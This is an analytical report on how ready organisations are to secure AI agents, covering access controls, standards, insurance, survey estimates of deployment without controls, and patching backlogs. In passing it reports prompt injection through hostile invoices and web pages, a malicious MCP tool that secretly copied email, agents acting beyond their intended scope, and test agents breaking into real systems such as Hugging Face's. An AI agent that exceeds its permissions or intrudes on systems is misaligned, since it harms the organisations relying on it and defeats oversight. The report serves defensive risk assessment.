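An inventory lists every agent, its owner and its access. The agencies recommend regularly comparing the list with the agents that are running and blocking any that aren't on it. The work takes longer than it sounds because some agents arrive in software updates and employees bring in others without telling anyone.

Next, the agent needs its own identity. NIST says people commonly share their passwords with agents, so no one can tell from the records whether the clerk or the agent approved a payment. This starts to matter at level 2, where both work on the same invoice. Many companies also give agents API keys, long-lived codes that let a program use a service. Anyone who copies a key can use it, and people often leave keys in unprotected files. A safer credential expires quickly and works only for a program that can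 prove it is the rightful holder. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such credentials in September.

Much of the necessary technology exists, but companies have to adapt it for agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) points out that older identity systems were designed for users who keep the same broad role for years and need checking only when they log in. But an agent may exist for five minutes and use six tools in that time.

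Least privilege is probably the most laborious access control, because someone has to work out what the agent needs and old software often offers only broad roles. The wholesaler's agent should be able to read invoices and orders and prepare payments to known accounts, but not change a supplier's bank details or its own permissions. Newer standards allow permissions as specific as paying one supplier up to a fixed amount, but the accounting software has to support those standards.

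Logging means recording what the agent read, which tools it used and what it did, somewhere the agent can't alter the record. At level 3 the clerk no longer sees every step, so the log becomes the main way to reconstruct a mistake. The agencies warn that these logs can be huge and repetitive, and somebody has to be able to find the important entries. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from October, adds that organisations should test and protect the monitoring systems themselves, and confirm that containment works before restarting an agent after an incident. These practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

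At level 4, the company lists the actions that need a person's approval. The agencies say the system's designers or operators must write this list rather than leave the choice to the agent. The list should be short, because people who face constant requests stop reading them, as Anthropic's experiment suggested and NIST warns. One remedy is to have a person approve a whole plan in advance. The approval screen can also be a security weakness, because an agent that can ask a person for information can also ask for a password.

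Testing means attacking the agent in a sandbox, with hostile invoices and broken tools, before it touches real accounts. Some testing is sensible at every level, but it matters most at level 5, where nobody catches the agent's mistakes. The company must repeat it whenever the model or the tools change. This stage currently offers the least assurance. The agencies say existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording, and that gaps in them make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A good result is therefore better evidence that the company found and fixed the obvious problems than that the agent is safe.

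Rollback is the ability to undo what an agent did and return to a version that worked. The wholesaler can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it usually can't take back a bank transfer. Holding each payment for a day before releasing it has much the same effect, because the wholesaler can cancel a bad payment if something alerts it in time, but suppliers wait slightly longer to be paid.

With these figures, all seven stages cost €42,000 and take 28 weeks if done one after another, or less if some overlap. Whether the last two are worth it depends mostly on volume. Suppose the wholesaler handles 25,000 invoices a year, 80% of them small bills from known suppliers, and the agent is reliable enough to pay those unchecked. Dropping the €1.50 check on each of those 20,000 invoices saves €30,000 a year. If repeat testing costs €7,200 a year, the company recovers the €18,000 it spent on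 testing and rollback in about nine and a half months. A company with a tenth as many invoices would save only €3,000 a year, less than the cost of repeat testing, and would do better to have its clerk keep checking them.

Security readiness is largely a fixed cost, so it should hold back small firms more than large ones. Vendors can reduce this difference by testing one agent for thousands of customers. But they can't decide what each customer's agent should have access to, and they have an interest in reporting that their own product passed.

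### Standards that don't exist yet

A company that wants to follow an official standard for securing agents will find mostly drafts. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is long and general, so the agency writes "overlays" that select and adapt the controls for a particular kind of system. NIST published a concept paper on overlays for AI in August 2025. More than a year later, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. The October 2026 update mainly changed the name, because an executive order now requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

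Work on agent identity has moved a little further. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Earlier that month it had published a concept paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST has since published blog posts on principles, and it plans to publish further guidance. In November NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and it is accepting comments until 18 December. The catalogue will give people a useful common vocabulary, but a wholesaler won't be able to use it to determine when its agent is secure enough to pay a bill.

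Agents also depend on shared protocols, which are rules for exchanging data. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to let any agent connect to any tool in the same way. It now supports over 170,000 tools. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) argue in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that MCP leaves much of the security work to developers and users. For example, the specification requires users to understand and consent to all access to their data, and the official directory of tools has put off scanning the tools' code for problems.

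Bucknall and colleagues describe what can happen as a result. An unofficial tool for sending email through the service Postmark behaved properly for 15 versions before it began secretly copying messages to an outside server. In another case, researchers tested online MCP servers that required authorisation and found flaws in how 96.6% of them registered new programs. The protocol's maintainers introduced a better method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so existing connections would still work.

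A protocol becomes harder to change as more people use it. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits pass certain commands to the computer's operating system without checking them. An attacker who could alter an agent's settings could therefore run any program. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the protocol assumes the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers were responsible for protecting them. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing tool of this type from launching until its author updated it. Bucknall and colleagues fear that changing MCP will keep getting harder, as it did with the internet's early protocols, although they don't claim to have measured any security deficit in MCP so far. They also note that a better protocol would not be enough, because the models could still be manipulated.

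### Insurers and auditors

An insurer could turn this advice into a requirement by refusing to cover companies that ignore it. There are signs of this happening, but insurers have no common set of conditions. Carrier Management (2026) reported in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI, and were not adding exclusions. QBE, for example, treats AI as amplifying existing risks, and still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI contributed to it.

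Most cyber insurance policies assume a security event such as a break-in, but an agent can lose money using access that the company gave it on purpose. If the wholesaler's agent pays a false invoice, arguably nobody broke into anything. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber loss. Some in the industry are also discussing exclusions for failures of a single AI model that would affect many customers at once. Insurers have few past claims to go on, so these risks are difficult to price.

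Other kinds of insurance have a similar gap. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) calls it "silent AI", meaning risks that a policy neither covers nor excludes. The law firm Fenwick says more insurers are narrowing cover through new definitions, exclusions and application questions, often without changing the headline terms. A company could therefore lose protection at renewal without noticing.

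There is less evidence that insurers demand particular controls. Mark Lynd says on a personal website that insurers now ask how many agents a company runs and whether each has its own identity, and that shared accounts increasingly lead to exclusions or higher prices. If he is right, insurers are starting to enforce the first two stages of the checklist. But Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* describes conversations about safeguards as inconsistent across the market, so companies can't yet rely on their insurer to tell them what readiness requires.

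Auditors have even less to enforce, because they normally test a company's controls against a published standard, and NIST's standard for agents is unfinished. They can still apply older rules. For example, auditors usually object if the person who adds a new supplier can also approve payments to it, and the same objection applies to an agent that can do both. A company with strict auditors may therefore have to limit its agent's access, whatever its insurer requires.

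### What the rules cost in efficiency

Companies buy agents to save time, but a heavily restricted agent may not save much. The Record reports that the NCSC's article mentioned one proposed defence against prompt injection, which the person who proposed it admitted would "massively limit" what agents can do. The six agencies rank efficiency below containment, and suggest that organisations consider scrapping low-value processes instead of giving them to an agent.

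Most of the controls, including a separate identity, narrow permissions and a log, take effort to set up but add almost no time to each invoice. Human approval is the expensive control, and the company can reserve it for large or unusual payments, which could do the most harm. If 5,000 of the wholesaler's 25,000 invoices need approval, checking them costs €7,500 a year instead of €37,500, so the company keeps 80% of the possible saving.

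This works for invoices because the company knows in advance what the agent will need. It works much less well for an open-ended job, such as finding out why sales fell. The agent may need the customer database, old emails and the public web, and nobody can list the files beforehand. The broad access that makes it useful also makes a hidden instruction on a web page dangerous. The company can block the agent from sending anything outside the organisation, or require it to ask before using a new source, but either restriction makes the agent less useful.

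Limiting agents to low-risk tasks also rules out some of the most valuable work, however well the system is designed. Careful companies may fall behind careless rivals, as Hendrycks argued. On the figures above, a rival wholesaler that skipped all seven stages would save €42,000 and could start about six months sooner. If nobody attacked it, its accounts would show the saving and no resulting loss.

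## How ready organisations are, and whether the unready wait

The bypass share is the proportion of unready organisations that deploy agents anyway. If it is close to zero, adoption can grow only as fast as security readiness does. If it is close to 100%, readiness hardly limits adoption, though it still affects how much damage agents do. Nobody seems to have surveyed the bypass share directly, so forecasters have to estimate it from separate survey questions about readiness, delay and deployment.

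### How many organisations are ready

Deloitte has one of the few usable definitions of readiness, and it found mature governance for agents at only 21% of organisations. Its examples of mature governance are clear rules about which decisions need human approval, monitoring that flags unusual behaviour as it happens, and records of everything an agent did. The wholesaler's approval and logging stages overlap with much of this. Deloitte doesn't mention testing or rollback, so a company could count as mature and still not be ready for an agent at the observer level.

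The Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners for the software company OpenText. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 15% of their organisations had fully adopted agents, 23% had partly adopted them, and 43% lacked "proper" risk and security controls. "Proper" is vague, and lacking such controls was the most common answer to a question about why an organisation would not adopt agents, so the other 57% do not necessarily have good controls.

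In the same survey, 65% of top executives said their organisation had tools or processes for responding to misuse such as prompt injection, but only 35% of staff and technicians said so. Staff are more likely to know whether such tools exist, and Deloitte surveyed leaders, so its 21% is probably too high.

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey by Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Asked whether they needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, 87% said yes. The survey did not define maturity, and a well-run company could also say yes. The split by size is more informative. Among companies with revenue below $5 billion, 90% said yes, compared with 70% of larger ones, as one would expect if security readiness is largely a fixed cost.

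The best independent figures come from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers a representative sample of 2,112 businesses questioned between August and December 2025. Of these businesses, 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Within that group, 24% had security practices for managing AI's risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The question was about AI tools in general, and a business could presumably answer yes if it had only told staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot.

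Many British businesses also lack ordinary security measures that an agent would depend on. Only 29% have a list of their critical assets, 48% do any security monitoring, and 25% have a formal plan for responding to incidents. Among large businesses the figures are 70%, 91% and 76%.

Two recent surveys of specific controls for agents disagree badly, even though such surveys should be more precise than questions about maturity. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey of 202 enterprises by Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence, a security company. *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (DIGIT, 2026) covers a survey of 900 British and American technology leaders by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents.

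| Control | EMA | Gravitee |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent has its own identity | 54.5% require and enforce this | 17% |
| The organisation can stop an agent quickly | 32.2% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes | 6% can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour |
| The organisation can reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago | Up to 54% | About 12.5% |

EMA's figures are three to five times as high as Gravitee's. The questions differ somewhat, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, and some respondents are probably guessing. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents access on the principle of least privilege.

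Roughly a fifth to a quarter of organisations interested in AI therefore describe themselves as ready in some sense. The share that has everything on the wholesaler's list must be smaller, but no survey shows by how much.

### Reports of delay

Three surveys from around the beginning of 2026 suggest that unready companies do wait. Dynatrace surveyed 919 senior leaders at large enterprises and found that about half of their agent projects were still in pilots or earlier trials, and 52% of the leaders named security, privacy or compliance as a barrier (Williams, 2026, *Security fears keep half of agentic AI stuck in pilots*). Docker, which makes software for packaging and isolating programs, surveyed more than 800 developers and decision-makers, and 40% named security as the main obstacle to building agents. Apono, which sells access controls, surveyed 250 senior security professionals, and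 98% said that security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope (Mitchell, 2026, *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*).

Apono's 98% figure combines two groups of respondents. 77% reported "moderate slowdowns or additional scrutiny", which could mean one extra meeting. The other 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope, and reducing an agent's scope is often a way to deploy it sooner. So the survey shows that about a fifth of security teams had a large effect on projects, not that nearly all of them held agents back. Every respondent also agreed that attacks on agents would do more damage than traditional attacks. Security professionals are rarely unanimous, which suggests that the question was leading or the sample unusual.

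The pilots in Dynatrace's survey are weak evidence of delay because any fast-growing technology has many of them. If the number of projects doubles every year and each pilot lasts a year, half of all projects will be in pilot even when nothing holds them up. In the same survey, 13% of organisations used fully autonomous agents and another 64% used a mixture of autonomous and supervised ones, so 77% apparently had at least some autonomous agents. Docker's respondents were not waiting either, since 60% of their organisations already had agents in production. Docker describes many teams as in "leap-of-faith mode" with MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, because they use it without the guarantees they would normally demand.

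All three sponsors sell products that would help with the problem they found. The July 2025 survey that Fortune reported had sponsors with different interests, Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services ran it, and 31% of respondents named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*. That is lower than Dynatrace's 52%, but the questions were not identical, so sponsorship may not explain the whole gap.

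It is also hard to know how far to trust the reasons people give. Ponemon asked why an organisation *would not* adopt agents. Lacking proper controls is a more respectable answer than being unable to think of a use for them, and respondents could choose both. Firms' plans may be better evidence than their stated reasons. American firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly well over six months, but TechInformed reports that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries.

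EMA's figures on cancelled pilots are more useful because they describe what companies did. Companies had paused indefinitely or formally ended 30% of their agent pilots, and security was a major factor in 48.5% of these cases. So about 15% of pilots stopped at least partly because of security, which is a real effect but well short of 98%. Stopping a pilot doesn't always remove the risk. EMA found that many of the abandoned agents had received passwords and access to live systems, which nobody had removed afterwards.

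The independent data also shows some caution. One small British firm told DSIT's interviewers that its only AI was a heavily restricted chatbot on its website, because it wanted to get the rest right. Another wanted something like an accountancy qualification for AI before giving it access to the company's spreadsheets. Security teams may be among the slower adopters. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, cites research by the security company Flashpoint in which only 25% of such teams had actively deployed AI.

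### Carrying on after an incident

Many companies have had trouble with agents they had already deployed, which suggests that lack of readiness does not reliably stop deployment. In EMA's survey, agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of enterprises. This figure seems to combine the 29% that suffered a measurable impact with the 35.6% that caught a near miss before it did serious harm. Meanwhile, 46% were expanding agents across several departments. Gravitee found that 52% of organisations had experienced a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the previous year.

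The highest figure comes from ServiceNow, another software vendor, and was reported in October by Kelly (2026) in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*. This can't be true of British firms in general, because DSIT found that only 21% of them had adopted any AI tools by late 2025, and 43% had noticed a cyber breach or attack of any kind in the previous year. ServiceNow must have surveyed firms that use agents much more than the average firm does, defined an incident very broadly, or done both.

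A company that deploys more agents after an incident may be acting sensibly, for example if it found that an agent had too much access and fixed this first. Gravitee's survey found that 17% of companies changed nothing after an incident, so most presumably changed something. The survey also found that financial firms had comparatively strong controls but reported the most incidents, at 66%. They may use agents for more work, or better monitoring may help them notice more incidents.

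Vanson Bourne's survey is better evidence of companies deploying AI before their controls are ready. Among those that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% had lost track of what their AI was doing or what permissions their agents had. Of the managers surveyed, 87% wanted quicker approval for AI projects, and 91% of that group thought their approach to approving and controlling AI needed to be more effective. But 45% ranked governance and access controls among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible.

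Small firms may bypass security when choosing software, without discussing AI. DSIT asked businesses how they chose software in general. Only 22% considered security to a large extent, while 38% said it was not a major concern because they bought from established companies, and 12% did not consider it at all. One medium-sized wholesale or retail firm moved to a customer database that didn't support two-step login. Its interviewee had raised the problem beforehand, but said "it still didn't stop us adopting it".

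### Employees who don't wait

A company can decide to wait while its employees use AI anyway. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collects much of the evidence. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the world, 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Those figures mostly describe chatbots. For agents, the best evidence comes from nearly 10,000 software developers' machines, where 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory.

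An unapproved agent is a bigger problem than an unapproved chatbot because it acts with the employee's own permissions. It can also create more unapproved tools. If an employee asks an agent to automate a weekly report, the agent may write a script, schedule it and leave it running after everyone has forgotten it. In a simple model by Canale and Soulis, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially once they multiply faster than the company retires them. For example, suppose every 100 tools lead to 20 new ones each month. If the company removes 10% a month, 100 tools become about 314 after a year. If it removes 25% a month, they fall to about 54. Canale and Soulis present the model as an argument and have not measured these rates.

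Finding the tools is difficult. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers, and in their tests a single scan caught an intermittently running agent about one time in three. Banning AI doesn't seem to work well either. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne that "blocking access doesn't work" and admitted to uploading company information to a personal AI app despite understanding the risk.

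Official American figures suggest a smaller problem. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the share of firms whose workers used AI was only five percentage points higher than the share that used it in a business function, so unofficial use alone may account for only a few per cent of firms. But the person who fills in a government form for a company may not know what staff are hiding. Some workers are also reluctant to use AI at all. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, reports Gallup data in which nearly half of workers who don't use AI had ethical objections or worried about privacy and security. The figure combines these reasons, and more secure tools would remove only the worries about privacy and security.

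Shadow AI makes the bypass share ambiguous. If a company has banned agents and a tenth of its staff use them anyway, it should count as waiting in a tally of organisations' decisions, but not in an estimate of how many insecure agents are running.

### OpenClaw

Individuals and large companies have responded very differently to OpenClaw, a free agent that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as a weekend project in November 2025. After it went viral in late January, 60,000 people starred it (roughly, bookmarked it) on the software-sharing site GitHub within four days. By April it had more than 3 million monthly users, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026).

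OpenClaw's security was poor. Researchers eventually identified 1,184 malicious add-ons in its marketplace, and in late March more than 15,000 copies on the open internet had known flaws that let an attacker run commands on them. The program prompts users for approval before each action, but Li and colleagues report that most users choose "allow always". That one click in effect moves the agent from the approver level to close to the observer level.

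Large companies held back from OpenClaw, which in April had no customers in the Fortune 500, the list of America's largest companies by revenue. It lacked features that such companies expect, including central control of logins and permissions and a record of what the agent did. This evidence is limited because OpenClaw is free, so a company can use it without being a customer, and employees can install it without telling anybody.

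These companies were still using some agents. About 400 companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and Uber, were using LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents that lets developers pause an agent and inspect its work, though it had less than a tenth as many GitHub stars as OpenClaw. Other developers soon produced hardened versions of OpenClaw, such as Tencent's ClawPro for Chinese businesses. Security seems to have affected which agent large companies chose more than whether they used one. Among individuals, it had little visible effect until perhaps late March, when OpenClaw's growth on GitHub slowed as the press reported its flaws. The slowdown could equally have been the end of a craze.

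### How the web became secure

The web is a precedent for technology spreading before it is secure. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, had no encryption, so anyone on the network between a reader and a website could read or alter the traffic. Engineers published a standard for the encrypted version, HTTPS, in 2000. But Bucknall and colleagues note that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller sites didn't support HTTPS at all.

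HTTPS worked, but site owners had to pay for a certificate and go through a notoriously difficult installation, and they had little to lose from an insecure site. It became widespread because Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easy to install, browsers began warning people about insecure sites, and the US government required HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016. Damaging incidents had not been enough to make the internet secure. In 1988 a self-copying program disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet, yet expensive viruses were still common in the 2000s.

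Payments were the exception, using HTTPS early because the payment card industry insisted on it. This suggests that agents that pay suppliers could become secure sooner than agents that write reports, if banks or card companies refuse to deal with insecure agents.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar measures for agents, such as free tools that scan MCP servers for problems, warnings when an agent connects to an unverified tool, and purchasing rules at government agencies and large companies. These could plausibly work faster than their counterparts did for the web, because a handful of AI companies control the software that most agents run on and can change its default settings.

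The comparison with HTTPS is too optimistic in one respect, because HTTPS solved the problem it was meant to solve and website owners only had to install it. Nobody has an equivalent fix for prompt injection, so free tools and warnings would spread only partial protection. The comparison may also be too pessimistic for individual companies. A website gained little from being more secure than its neighbours, but a company that limits its agent's access to the bank account benefits even if no other company does.

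### After the summer's incidents

Between July and September 2026, agents that AI companies were testing broke into real organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. The security and IT professionals in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026) thought the Hugging Face break-in had changed how people talked about agents but had not reduced enthusiasm for them. Several of these professionals work for security vendors, which benefit most when customers are both enthusiastic and worried about agents.

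Gravitee's surveys in April and November come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16%, while the share of leaders who called their organisation very prepared for an incident fell from 47% to 29%. The proportion of agents with monitoring and security barely changed, from 56% to 57%, so leaders perhaps lost confidence because they had learned from the incidents what being prepared would involve. A nearly constant proportion still leaves more agents unprotected as the total grows. At these rates, a company that went from 100 agents to 200 would have gone from 44 unprotected agents to 86.

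These figures make it very unlikely that the incidents stopped adoption. They can't show whether the incidents slowed it, because seven months of growth could include a fast spring and a slow autumn. Companies may have responded by reducing autonomy instead, which would fit the fall from 75% to 56% that Plumb reported for unreviewed changes to live systems. However, most of that evidence dates from August, before several of the incidents became public. A wholesaler could also reasonably have learned little from the incidents, since an experimental agent trained to attack computers has different tools and goals from one that matches invoices.

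### A range for the bypass share

None of the surveys reports how many of the firms without controls deploy agents anyway, but their separate totals put limits on the answer. In DSIT's survey, 21 of every 100 businesses had adopted AI, 4 were adopting it and 6 were considering it. About 7 of these 31 (24%) had security practices for AI, which leaves about 24 without them. Even if all 7 were adopters, the other 14 adopters had no such practices, so at least 58% of the 24 had adopted AI anyway. If adopters were as likely as the others to have security practices, the share was 68% (21/31).

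These figures are probably too high for agents, since they include chatbots, which need fewer controls. They also leave out firms that had not adopted AI because of security worries. Another 19% of businesses said they might adopt AI but had no plans to. If all of them wanted AI and were waiting until they could secure it, the minimum would fall from 58% to 32%.

The same method gives a wider range for large companies. In EMA's survey, 46% were expanding agents across departments and 32.7% used least privilege. Depending on how far the two groups overlap, between 20% and 68% of the companies that didn't use least privilege were expanding agents anyway. For public bodies, Gravitee found that a quarter ran more than 150 agents but only 8.8% could fully reconstruct an agent's actions. So between 18% and 27% of the bodies that couldn't do this ran more than 150 agents, and many more of them must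 have had at least one.

All of these estimates concern agents, or AI tools, in general. The bypass share looks much lower for agents that act alone where mistakes are expensive. In the Harvard survey, 9% of organisations had fully deployed agents and 12% had risk and governance controls fully in place, so every full deployer may have been ready. At most, the bypass share for full deployment was about 19%, counting only organisations that had deployed, piloted or explored agents. That survey is more than a year old. A newer but crude estimate combines two surveys. ChapsVision found that 24% of the large firms it surveyed had deployed a system that carries out tasks autonomously. If 79% of all the firms it surveyed lacked mature governance, as in Deloitte's survey, the bypass share was between 4% and 30%.

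The ranges in this table are judgements based on those limits.

| Type of organisation | Any agent in live use | An agent acting without review where mistakes are costly |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms without security staff | 40–80% | 10–60% |
| Large commercial firms | 25–65% | 5–30% |
| Banks, hospitals and public bodies | 20–60% | 5–25% |

Small firms have the highest range because they have few controls and tend to trust whatever their software supplier provides. Their range for unreviewed agents is close to a guess, because no survey covers it. Large firms have more staff responsible for raising objections, as OpenClaw's lack of Fortune 500 customers suggests. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also face stricter regulators and auditors, but Gravitee's figures suggest that they may not be much more willing to wait.

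The data constrain these ranges only weakly. A stricter definition of readiness would class more firms as unready, including many that already use agents, and this would usually raise the bypass share even if no firm changed its behaviour. The surveys also tend to reach people who are already working on AI. Docker found that 60% of its respondents had agents in production, yet only 50–60% of the very largest American firms in information, finance and professional services used any AI at all around the end of 2025. The American figures have a weakness too, since only about 10% of the sampled businesses responded, although that was still about 117,000 businesses, according to a summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

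DSIT, EMA and Gravitee already know which of their respondents lack a given control and which use AI or agents. They could each narrow the ranges by publishing how many respondents fall into both groups.

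## Whether software can be patched fast enough

An agent is only as secure as the software it runs on and connects to. If the wholesaler's accounting program has a flaw, an attacker may be able to change supplier records without tricking the agent. In 2026 the number of recorded flaws more than doubled, mostly because AI helped people find them. Someone has to fix each flaw and install the fix. That work could delay agent adoption or give companies a reason to adopt agents sooner.

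### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source library, a piece of free code that the wholesaler's accounting program includes. The researcher privately tells the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the library. The maintainer confirms the flaw, writes a fix and releases a new version. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. The accounting software company then has to put the new version into its program and release an update, which the wholesaler's IT staff test and install.

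| Step | Who does it | Why work piles up |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, software companies and attackers | It mostly doesn't, now that AI can search code |
| Report | The finder | People have to check whether the AI's findings are real |
| Fix | The maintainer | False reports take time to reject, and fixes take time to write |
| Release | The maintainer, then companies that reuse the code | Many companies release updates only on set dates |
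| Testing | Each organisation's IT staff | An update may break other software |
| Installation | Each organisation's IT staff | Managers must approve the change and agree a time for it |

People who find a new flaw usually keep it private for about 90 days to give the maintainer time to fix it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Once the fix is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, which puts organisations that haven't installed the fix in more danger.

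A maintainer writes a fix once, but every organisation that uses the software has to install it, and how quickly that happens depends on the organisation's own capacity. If AI helps maintainers clear their backlog faster, those organisations will have a longer backlog of fixes to install.

### The surge in recorded flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

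Much of the increase is recent. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of the year. If that count is comparable with the 97,664, new CVEs rose from about 7,200 a month through August to about 16,000 a month since. Part of the longer-term growth is unrelated to AI, because the CVE programme now lets more organisations issue CVE numbers.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says it has stayed stable, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists far fewer in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that CISA had added 217 of this year's roughly 95,000 flaws by 10 November, or about 0.2%.

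The two lists also suggest different trends. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's list rose 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The urgent part of a security team's work has either doubled or grown by just over a third, depending on which list is the better guide.

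Microsoft's monthly fixes have risen unevenly. They averaged about 100 before June, then reached 975 in September, more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November. Microsoft's previous record for a full year was 1,261, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Attackers were already exploiting five of the flaws when the fixes came out, three in September and one each in October and November.

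Companies install most of Microsoft's fixes in bundles, so 14 times as many fixes doesn't mean 14 times as many installations. The extra work is probably in testing, since a bigger bundle changes more things that could go wrong.

### Why so few AI-found flaws have fixes

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April, gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes some of the results in a ledger. By 2 November it had reported 37,966 findings, 7,349 of them in the ledger. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn entries from the ledger, which left 5,276. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and it had not yet reported the other 193 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers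 Few Fixes*). So only about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers were marked as fixed.

The gap between findings and fixes is widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger in the eight weeks after 8 September.

That 4% probably understates what maintainers have done. Garrity's own search turned up 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, so the ledger seems to be out of date. About 63% of its entries had appeared since 8 September, so many maintainers may have had less than the usual 90 days to fix the flaws. Presumably somebody else had already found and fixed some of the 1,654 duplicates. The ledger also covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco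 can fix flaws in their own products without appearing in it.

Some of the 4,866 may not be real flaws, though. The 5,276 that Poireault describes as validated are just the entries left after subtracting duplicates and withdrawn ones. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed only about 6,000, because it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

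Anthropic's remedy was a scanning tool that lets maintainers request a search of their code and sort through the results themselves, which shifts work from Anthropic's queue to theirs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, rejected 19 of the 34 reports he examined, rated six as low severity and had not yet decided on nine. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real. Curl is one project and may be unusual, but even a wrong report takes a maintainer's time. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bug-reporting programmes at curl and at the security company HackerOne to backlogs of this kind.

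Software companies with paid staff have sped up much more. Anthropic wrote in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual, and that the database company Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Oracle has also moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web. Anthropic benefits from such stories, but Microsoft's totals show a similar trend. The shortage of people to write fixes therefore looks worst in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. For large companies' products, the main delay is now probably in customers installing the patches.

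### How long organisations take to install fixes

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of incidents and through stolen passwords in 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws. The Center for Internet Security adds that the average time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43, while the typical organisation had about 50% more critical flaws. The 43-day average presumably covers only flaws that organisations finished fixing, in which case it understates how long fixes take.

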